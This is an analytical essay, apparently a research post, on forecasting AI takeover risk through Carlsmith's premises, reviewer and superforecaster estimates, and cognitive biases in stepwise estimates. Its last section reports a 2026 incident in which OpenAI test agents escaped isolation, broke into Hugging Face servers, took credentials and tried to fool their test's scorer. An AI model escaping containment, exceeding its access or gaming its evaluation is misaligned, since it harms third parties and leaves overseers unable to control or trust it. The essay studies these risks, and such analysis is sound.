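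He also says he mostly counts only catastrophic disempowerment in premise five. He expects people to fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals, so he thinks the systems that do take over will mostly have goals that are nearly right, such as maximizing true economic output but neglecting opera. He leaves most of these mild takeovers out of premise five, and says he would have given premise six a lower probability if he had included them.

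Suppose that including them would double his probability for premise five to 40%. His probability for premise six would then have to fall from 50% to 25% to keep the chance of catastrophe the same. His joint probability for premises four and five would be 26%, the same as Carlsmith's, and their whole disagreement about these two premises would appear in premise six instead.

### Where the other reviewers put their doubts

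Garfinkel found Carlsmith's chapter on correction reasonably persuasive and gave 50% and 30% without a separate reason for either number. In his copy of the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he did explain that he found the second one hard to estimate because, outside dramatic scenarios such as everyone being killed, he wasn't sure how to picture humans accidentally and permanently losing power.

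Garfinkel gives the example of *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a world run by computer emulations of human brains. He could see arguments both for and against saying that humans in that world had been disempowered. Carlsmith answers that it depends partly on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people intended the change. If the emulations took over through a long series of voluntary trades, but most people would not have wanted the result on reflection, he considers it an edge case. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities for premise five if they classify that case differently.

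Garfinkel disagrees more with Carlsmith about premise three, which he puts at 15%. He notes that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, whereas no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He thinks it is still an open question whether a murderous AI system is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers. His doubts about premise three and about when APS systems will arrive lower his total, 0.4%, more than his answers to premises four and five do.

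Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures, consistent with his 40% for premise four. He gave premise five 50%, which is higher than Carlsmith's estimate. He gave premise six 80%, and suggested a reason to doubt it, which is that in some of the worlds where AI systems take power, humans ought to have given it to them anyway.

Nearly all of Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's doubt about this part of the argument concerns premise five. Thorstad is skeptical that any disempowerment would be permanent. Given the first three premises, he puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 30%, but he thinks only one such disaster in 200 would lead to disempowerment. Moving the bar would make little difference to his joint probability, because even if premise four were certain, it would be very low unless he changed his mind about what happens after a disaster.

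Anonymous 2 thought that warning shots and corrective feedback might come from people misusing AI. Damage from misuse doesn't count toward premise four, since the system is doing what its user wants, but it could still lead to laws and defenses that later help against misaligned systems. The "far below 1%" for premise five needs some caution because Anonymous 2 also gave premise six far less than 0.1%, which the summary of the reviews flags as a possible misreading. That number would make sense as the overall chance of catastrophe, but it is a strange estimate of how bad permanent disempowerment would be if it happened. If the answer to premise five was also an overall chance, it shouldn't be multiplied by the 80%.

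At the pessimistic end, Kokotajlo thought disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had occurred, which was consistent with his low opinion of how civilization would respond to warnings. Wallace objected mainly to the earlier premises. He suspected that nobody would learn to build APS systems without also learning a good deal about how AI goals work, and he doubted that developers would instill those goals with anything as crude as training data. His high probabilities for premises four and five were conditional on this optimism being wrong.

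Lifland emphasized that many people might build dangerous systems. He argued that preventing one system from taking over isn't enough, because humanity has to reach a state in which no one will deploy a system that could. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important and that his report could have stressed it more. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a high-impact failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 88%, close to Lifland's 90% for premise four. Real developers would copy each other's methods and learn from each other's accidents, so their chances of failure wouldn't be independent, and the true figure could be much lower.

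### The Good Judgment project

The other reviewers were superforecasters, a term that the forecasting company Good Judgment uses for people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-making fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the superforecasting project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work, which also covered forecasts about the arrival and dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

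Twenty-one superforecasters first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views and revise their forecasts as a team. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. The published result for each question is the median of everyone's most recent forecasts.

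Carlsmith had to interpret some of the individual forecasts. One forecaster gave two sets of numbers because the answer depended on the definition of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Another was recorded as answering 0.01% on several questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review supported vaguer answers, such as "less than 0.5%", or no answer at all. These changes affected the spreadsheet of individual forecasts, whose medians differ from the final medians.

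| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith, all premises so far | Superforecasters, all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact harm | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
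| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters put the probability that the first four premises all come true at 10.4%, and Carlsmith put it at 13.5%, which is close to agreement for estimates this rough. The superforecasters gave a much lower probability to premise four, a trillion dollars of damage, but they were more confident in the first three. The large disagreement is about whether such a disaster would end in the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's numbers imply that two in five would, and the superforecasters' numbers imply one in twenty.

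The superforecasters' medians put the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster that leaves humans alive and in control at 9.9%, slightly above Carlsmith's 8.1%. A government concerned mainly with preventing very expensive AI failures would therefore draw similar conclusions from both sets of numbers, but one concerned mainly with losing control would not.

The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than Carlsmith for both premise four and premise five, so no change to the bar can reconcile their estimates with his. Their medians for the two premises multiply to 1.25%, compared with his 26%.

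Carlsmith wrote that he had lowered his estimate a little in response. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust the superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already accounted for the many thoughtful people who consider the risk lower than he does. Still, he accepted that high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his own view, so to be consistent, he had to become less confident when their numbers were low.

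He added that much of the disagreement may be about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about in writing and may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the 5% for premise five just because the arguments for it seem weak. But superforecasters earn their reputations on questions whose outcomes become known, and nobody has been able to check a forecast about what happens after a misaligned AI system does a trillion dollars of damage.

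### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them directly for the chance that all six premises would come true, the median was 1%. The two numbers can differ without either being a mistake, because the chain rule applies to one person's coherent probabilities, and a list of medians usually combines the answers of different people.

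Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to premises four and five. The first says 20% and 80%, the second says 80% and 20%, and the third says 20% and 20%. Their joint probabilities are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median joint probability is 16%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying these medians gives only 4%, the same as the third forecaster's estimate. This is well below the 16% chance of disempowerment that the first two forecasters agree on, because they divide that probability differently between the premises.

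Forecasters who have different bars in mind would divide the probability this way. A vague bar can therefore distort a group's result even when it doesn't distort any individual's total.

Multiplying the medians can also overstate the median joint probability. If the third forecaster had said 80% and 80%, the medians would multiply to 64%, but the median joint probability would still be 16%. This happened with Carlsmith's reviewers, whose medians of 65% and 50% multiply to about 33%, while the median of their joint probabilities is 20%.

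Multiplying averages causes a similar problem. Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 average 37.5% for premise four and 55% for premise five, which multiply to 21%. But neither reviewer puts the joint probability above 13%, and the average of their joint probabilities is 11%. Someone who trusted both equally should divide that 11% by 37.5%, which gives 29% for premise five. This is much closer to Aschenbrenner's 20% than to Anonymous 1's 90% because Aschenbrenner thought a trillion-dollar disaster was more likely, so such a disaster would be evidence for Aschenbrenner's view.

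Combining answers in this way may not explain the whole gap between 0.2% and 1%. People sometimes give a higher number when asked about a conclusion directly than when they multiply its steps, and Good Judgment added a question about this "multiple-stage fallacy" to its survey. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to anyone using the superforecasters' 5% for premise five. If their 1% total and their medians for the first three premises and the last one are right, premises four and five must have a joint probability of about 6%, nearly five times the product of their medians. With premise four at 25%, premise five would have to be about 24%. The missing probability could equally belong to other premises, so this is only an upper estimate of how far off the 5% might be if the other medians are sound.

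The superforecasters' answers to the additional AGI questions are hard to compare with their answers on Carlsmith's argument. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these give 2.4%, which is more than twice their total for Carlsmith's argument but covers a much longer period. The questions also define the technology differently. The same group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, and Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions could justify so large a gap.

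### Other ways to define two levels of harm

A trillion dollars is one way to mark a level of harm below existential catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, used another. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven people who were skeptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it worked through their strong disagreement in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The project considered existential catastrophe and a broader set of very bad outcomes, which included declines in population and very low self-reported well-being.

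These criteria would sort disasters differently from Carlsmith's. An AI system that wrecked the financial system could easily do a trillion dollars of damage without reducing the world's population. A population decline large enough to count would almost certainly cost more than a trillion dollars, so FRI's population threshold is much higher than Carlsmith's. The well-being threshold is harder to compare, because people could be miserable under a human government with powerful AI, or fairly content in a world where AI systems had quietly taken control.

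If existential catastrophe always counted as one of FRI's very bad outcomes, the ratio of FRI's two probabilities would give the chance of existential catastrophe after such an outcome. That still would not be an estimate of Carlsmith's premise five, because the outcome might have nothing to do with a misaligned system seeking power. The two could be compared only if forecasters also said how many of the very bad outcomes came from misaligned power-seeking and how many passed the trillion-dollar bar.

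Policymakers have a similar problem with "loss of control," a term that overlaps with both of Carlsmith's premises. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to address this kind of risk, but the EU code and the International AI Safety Report define it differently. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of "loss of control" might mean an incident that engineers contain within a week or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Readers would need to know which before comparing that 10% with the numbers in the tables above.

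## Whether splitting the risk into steps distorts the estimate

Moving the bar leaves the total unchanged only if a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. People answer one question at a time, and the way a question divides up the possibilities can affect their answers. Someone who estimates premises four and five and multiplies them may get a different number than if she estimated the probability of disempowerment directly.

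Many people who worry about AI risk think that long lists of premises make estimates too low, but experiments on human judgment suggest that some ways of dividing up an event make it seem more likely.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to a style of argument he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer lists several stages on the way to some outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. He says this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

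*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance of the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

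The entry allows that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. Silver more likely misjudged the last two stages, because a candidate who had passed the first four was probably much stronger than he had thought. Raising the chance of passing both from 25% to 75% would triple the forecast, from 1.6% to 4.7%. The right correction is probably smaller, since some of the market's confidence must have come from news that nobody could have predicted in August.

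Yudkowsky identifies three problems with arguments that split an outcome into steps, and Carlsmith raises much the same worries about his own six premises. One is that people don't adjust their estimates for the later premises enough when they assume the earlier ones are true, which was apparently Silver's mistake.

People also avoid very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Suppose a forecaster replaced the trillion-dollar bar with a series of bars at $1, $10, $100 and so on up to $1 trillion. Even if she takes the first dollar of harm for granted, 12 steps remain. To reach Carlsmith's 65%, her answers would have to average about 96.5%. If she never goes above 90%, her total can't exceed about 28%, however dangerous she thinks AI is.

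One reader of the expert reviews pointed out that giving a step a probability of 100% is the same as leaving it out, so anyone willing to leave a step out should be willing to give it 100%. This is a sensible check when the bar is so low that AI systems would almost certainly pass it. It is less helpful when the bar is $1 trillion, because there is real doubt about whether they would pass it.

Finally, the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this, which is why he calls his estimate a lower bound. When he discussed the draft report online, he said that almost any catastrophe of the kind he had in mind would make premises four to six true, so if a premise failed in such a catastrophe, it would most likely be the second or third. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive to do so. He didn't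 think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. His claim about premise four holds only if losing control counts as damage, since a quiet takeover might otherwise cause too little damage to meet the bar.

### In defense of steps

Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether and calls it "a doomed methodology." One of his examples of how badly it can go was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that they can later be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replied that he had avoided most of the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

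His probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he thought simulating a revived person's brain was unlikely to cost too much, because computers would probably be very cheap by then. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much to the estimate. He wanted cryonics to work and wasn't looking for extra obstacles. Before building the model, he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

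Kaufman admitted that his first version had so many categories for unspecified failures that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other" reasons, and he later had to correct this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine three surprising events and then judge a fourth as if the first three had really happened, and he considered this a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

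Kaufman still thinks steps usually help. Companies often estimate the share of website visitors who will buy something by estimating the share who get through each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a company can count how many people reach each stage and correct its estimates within days. Nobody has such counts for what follows a trillion-dollar AI disaster, so the method's success in business is only weak evidence that it works here.

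Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true. Someone who estimates disempowerment directly might picture a capable, hostile AI system and forget that it also has to get past whatever defenses people build after its first attacks. A flaw in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith even suggests that it might be valuable to expand his six premises into many more, to bring out requirements the six don't mention.

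A forecaster who joined the discussion of the draft similarly said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as wars, and that good forecasters often correct for this by breaking such events into steps. If he is right, an overall estimate that falls when someone adds steps may have become more accurate.

### Not updating on a trillion dollars of damage

If a forecaster fails to update, the total can depend on where the bar is, even if they get everything else right. The size of the effect can be worked out from the earlier example, in which alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy and the overall chance of disempowerment is 14%. If alignment is hard, damage passes $10 billion 98% of the time and $1 trillion 90% of the time. If it is easy, those figures are 70% and 20%.

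Suppose a forecaster correctly judges how likely the damage is to pass each bar, and how likely disempowerment would then be if alignment were hard and if it were easy. Her only mistake is to keep treating hard and easy alignment as equally likely after the damage has passed the bar.

| Bar | High-impact premise | Correct disempowerment premise | Her disempowerment premise | Her joint probability |
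|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 84% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| $1 trillion | 55% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
| Only disempowerment passes | 14% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

With the trillion-dollar bar, her joint probability is almost a third too low. The error is smaller with the $10 billion bar, because that much damage is fairly likely whether alignment is hard or easy, so she would learn less from it. The error disappears with a bar near zero, because she would learn nothing from seeing it passed, and with a bar that only disempowerment can pass, because premise five is then certain either way. The error is largest for bars in between, where a disaster would be evidence that alignment is hard but might not amount to disempowerment.

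A forecaster can guard against this distortion by estimating the hard and easy cases separately from the start and adding the results. In this example, the hard case contributes 13.5 percentage points to the total and the easy case 0.5. She doesn't have to imagine how a disaster would change her mind, because each estimate already uses the chance of disaster that applies in that case.

People might also update too much. Someone who has just pictured AI systems wrecking the world economy might find it hard to imagine humans recovering, and so might assign premise five too high a probability. Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little seems plausible for a surprise like Trump's success, but we can't infer from one political forecast how people would react to a hypothetical catastrophe.

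### Describing an event in more detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied a different effect, which can raise estimates. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability because the details remind them of possibilities they had overlooked or make familiar ones more prominent. Describing the alternatives to an event in more detail lowers the probability people give the event.

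In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the idea on doctors and medical students. They gave 59 doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% among doctors with the short list.

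Another of the experiments is closer to the problem of the bar, because it divided a continuous quantity into ranges. Fifty-two experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, but the total should have been 100% because exactly one of the four had to happen.

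Levels of AI damage can be divided in the same way. If one group of forecasters estimated the chance that damage would stay below $1 trillion, another the chance that it would exceed $1 trillion before humans contained it, and a third the chance of disempowerment, their averages might well add up to more than 100%. Quoting only the third group's average would then probably overstate the risk of disempowerment.

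Carlsmith's questionnaire should mostly avoid this problem, because each premise is either true or false. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same heart patient, half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay and half his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people don't simply exaggerate whatever a question asks about. Their estimates add up to more than 100% when each question names one possibility and lumps several others together.

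What reviewers read before answering could still affect their estimates. A detailed account of how AI systems might take over, with stolen computing power, hidden copies and manipulated officials, could raise the probability they give premise five, and an equally detailed account of how people might stop the systems could lower it. Aschenbrenner had a list of such defenses, and he gave premise five only 20%. He may have had good reasons for that number, but support theory predicts a lower answer from anyone with such a list in mind.

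The same effect can change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked another 148 students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with fever and headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% would have ordered the scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious conditions. The researchers advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. For premise five, that would mean describing the ways humans might keep control as specifically as the ways they might lose it.

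TFD, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that adding the probabilities of separate routes to an outcome can inflate an estimate, just as multiplying the probabilities of steps can shrink it. Suppose there are ten separate routes to disempowerment, each with a true probability of 1%. Someone who gives each route 3% will get a total of 30% instead of 10%, though no single estimate will look unreasonable. TFD notes that people seldom do this sum explicitly and more often say that there are many ways for something to happen, letting the reader conclude that it must be likely.

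### Drifting toward equal shares

The number of categories in a question can also affect the answers, even if the descriptions are equally detailed. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's estimates are biased toward an equal share for each category listed, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally and then adjust too little for what they know.

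Fox and Clemen found the drift in five studies covering separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis were also susceptible. They argue that lists reminding people of possibilities can't fully explain the drift, so support theory doesn't fully account for it.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered replication of earlier experiments by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. The researchers call it mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original and two parts of it had no consistent support. Letting people express uncertainty may not help much, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same drift among non-experts who gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

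Suppose a questionnaire takes the first three premises as given and lists three outcomes: damage stays below the bar, damage passes the bar but humans contain it, or AI systems disempower humanity. A respondent who divides probability equally among them would give disempowerment 33%. If the questionnaire adds a lower bar at $10 billion, splitting the first outcome in two, the same approach gives 25%, even though nothing about the world has changed. An equal split on each of Carlsmith's two successive yes-or-no questions also gives 25% (50% × 50%).

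People who know anything about AI won't simply give equal shares. The illustrative table below assumes that every answer moves a fifth of the way from the forecaster's considered view toward an equal share. One forecaster puts the chance of disempowerment at 26%, as in the thousand-world example, and the other, a skeptic, puts it at 1%. For the sequence of questions, the first forecaster uses the bars from that example, while the skeptic chooses bars that make every step equally likely.

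| Format | Equal shares | Forecaster at 26% | Skeptic at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about disempowerment | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| Three listed outcomes | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| Four listed outcomes | 25% | 26% | 6% |
| Two questions in a row (one bar) | 25% | 26% | 3% |
| Four questions in a row (three bars) | 6% | 20% | 2% |

For the forecaster at 26%, the drift makes the direct answer too high and the answer with three bars too low. With one bar at $1 trillion, the errors in the two premises almost cancel. A single bar at $10 billion would give 27%, and one at $16 trillion would give 26%. So if this were the only bias, the number of bars would matter much more than where they were set.

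All five formats make the skeptic's answer too high, and the direct question inflates it by far the most. Adding steps brings the answer closer to what the skeptic thinks, so anyone who objects that steps lower the total has to say which total was right. By the same calculation, reluctance to give extreme probabilities would have made the superforecasters' 5% for premise five too high. Someone who thinks 5% is far too low needs a different explanation, such as a failure to update on the disaster.

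The finding that knowledge weakens the drift is only partly reassuring here. AI researchers know more than most people about how the systems work, but nobody has seen what happens after misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Even well-informed people might therefore fall back on something close to 50% for premise five. The reviewers' median was exactly 50%, though a group with good reasons for being uncertain might also give that answer.

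### Evidence from people who estimated this risk

Carlsmith's appendix includes a three-premise version of his argument, which merges the last three premises of the original into one step. If splitting those premises had lowered his estimate, he should have given the merged step a probability above their product of about 25%, but he gave it 20%.

This is weak evidence against the bias, because the two versions cover slightly different conditions and he tried to make them agree. He says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He doubts that the exercise does much to prevent bias, though he found it somewhat helpful as a check. The appendix also restates the argument as a list of ways for things to go well, but most of its probabilities are 100% minus the originals.

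Garfinkel's probabilities for the individual steps multiplied to 0.4%. He later said he was surprised by how small that was, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased his estimate downward, even if the risk does require many things to happen. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

If 2% was Garfinkel's real view, his six answers together made the risk look five times too small. Modest errors could produce that gap, since it would be enough for each answer to be a little under a quarter too low. Premises four and five probably can't account for the whole gap, because their joint probability would have to rise from the 15% he gave them to 75%. His first impression may also have been wrong, and going through the steps may have corrected it.

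Kokotajlo's overall view was also somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six answers, and he attributed this partly to the multiple-stage fallacy. But both men knew the argument well, and neither wrote down a direct estimate before seeing the steps. An experiment would need people who had done so, or a separate group who had never seen the steps.

The superforecasters' questionnaire came closer to such a test. It explained that people might fail to take the earlier premises into account or might avoid extreme probabilities, then asked whether each forecaster's multiplied estimate differed from a direct one, and in which direction. But the question began by saying that the premises might bias people toward lower numbers, so a forecaster who reported a higher direct estimate might have been describing a real difference or responding to the suggestion. The group's final figures can't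 settle the matter either, because multiplying medians can itself produce a gap like theirs.

The downward biases seem more important for someone who thinks disempowerment is fairly likely. Assuming a trillion-dollar disaster should raise her estimates for the later steps a lot, and she may not raise them enough. She may also leave out takeovers that don't satisfy every premise. For a skeptic, the tendency to give middling probabilities could easily matter more, and it would make the total too high. Vivid descriptions can bias either person's estimate up or down.

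None of these studies varied the bar, so they can't show how much it affects estimates of AI risk. A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to a $10 billion bar, a $1 trillion bar, both bars or no bar, and ask everyone the same question about disempowerment at the end. Comparing the multiplied totals from the two single-bar groups would measure the effect of where the bar is set, and the group with both bars would show the effect of adding a step. Forecasters would also need to say whether they counted loss of control as damage, because otherwise a real disagreement about quiet takeovers could be mistaken for bias.

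## How the AI incidents of 2026 measure up against low, middle and high bars

Most of the incidents discussed so far were invented or came from other fields, but a real AI incident occurred in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to. OpenAI published an account in August and let outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning.

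These accounts contain no sign of damage close to a trillion dollars. But the incident easily passes a low bar, and lawmakers and OpenAI have set several others between that one and a trillion dollars.

### Bars between zero and a trillion dollars

The lowest useful bar is any unauthorized real-world action by an AI system. An agent that gets into a stranger's server meets this bar, even if it only looks around. An attack inside a complete simulation doesn't, and neither does cheating on a test in a way that affects only the test.

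Two American states have set a much higher bar. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which an advanced AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

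The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and nearly the same wording. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither state counts a fall in the value of equity as property damage. If a rogue trading system reduced the value of shares by $2 trillion and did no other harm, it would not meet the states' bar, though many readers would say it met Carlsmith's.

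The states' $1 billion bar is a thousandth of Carlsmith's $1 trillion, and the two bars also measure different things. Carlsmith adds up damage across incidents, so 1,200 incidents that cost $900 million each would pass his bar, though none would pass the states'. The states also count some harm he leaves out, such as a model helping a terrorist build a weapon, because their laws cover misuse as well as misalignment.

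OpenAI's bar is closer to Carlsmith's. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By the figures Carlsmith cites, Hurricane Katrina's cost would fall slightly short of this bar and Chernobyl's would exceed it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the bar may change.

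Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents." California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

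The fourth category lets regulators count attempts separately from damage, which Carlsmith's high-impact premise does not do. But the categories fit together oddly, because a developer must report a model that escapes control and causes one broken arm, but may not have to report one that escapes and does $900 million of property damage without hurting or deceiving anyone.

Forecasters will get limited use out of these reports, which both states exempt from public records laws. California will start publishing anonymized totals in 2027 and New York in 2028. A yearly total could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not how close any of them came to a disaster.

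### A test score or power?

The agents in the July incident were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

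Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky workarounds as they put more reasoning into a task.

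The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly hadn't broken in to steal the answers, as it first appeared, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read that the scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way, so they then spent most of their effort trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so breaking into another company's systems gained them nothing on the test.

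A test score isn't power, but Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to seek power as a means to almost any objective, and the July agents fit that description fairly well. They collected login credentials and took control of servers. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began looking for access and information that might help the group. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced cheating, which became more common during the run. The behavior therefore came from a problem with the system's objectives, as Carlsmith's definition of "misaligned" requires.

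The attack was still far from what Thorstad says the argument for existential risk requires, which is a system that seeks enough power to disempower humanity. The agents sought control of the machines that might help them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues say the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons they could not determine. A system with a goal that outlasted the test would have had more reason to keep its access.

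It is less clear whether the agents met two other conditions of the high-impact premise. The premise is about deployed systems, but the main model was for internal research only. Carlsmith's category of unintentional deployment probably covers it, since the agents gained real influence that nobody meant to give them. The agents would also have to be APS systems. They could plan, and they reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, but breaking into one company doesn't show that they were better at hacking than the best humans.

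### The harm and the delay

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. On the way, they also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

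OpenAI's account gives no dollar figure for the damage. If the total were, say, $100 million, the incident would reach a tenth of the states' bar, and it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach Carlsmith's. The response may well have cost more than the break-in. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research," and Wijk and colleagues estimate that their brief investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. Counting the cost of the response as damage would change which bars the incident passes only if the delays were worth more than about $1 billion.

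OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5, security staff dealing with an outage removed some credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading that response didn't know about the board or understand its significance, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by July 8 and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

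An alert at OpenAI finally led to an investigation on July 19, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

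OpenAI caught a later case much faster. In September, a model in training reached the live internet without permission. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The table below compares these incidents with the three bars. It also includes a case that OpenAI found during its investigation, in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original and copied it.

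| Incident | Any unauthorized real-world action | Over $1 billion | Over $1 trillion | Time before OpenAI intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies software during a training task | No | No | No | Found afterward |
| Agents reach the internet during training, from May 26 | Yes | No sign of it | No | 40 days, and only in part |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from July 11 | Yes | No sign of it | No | 8 days |
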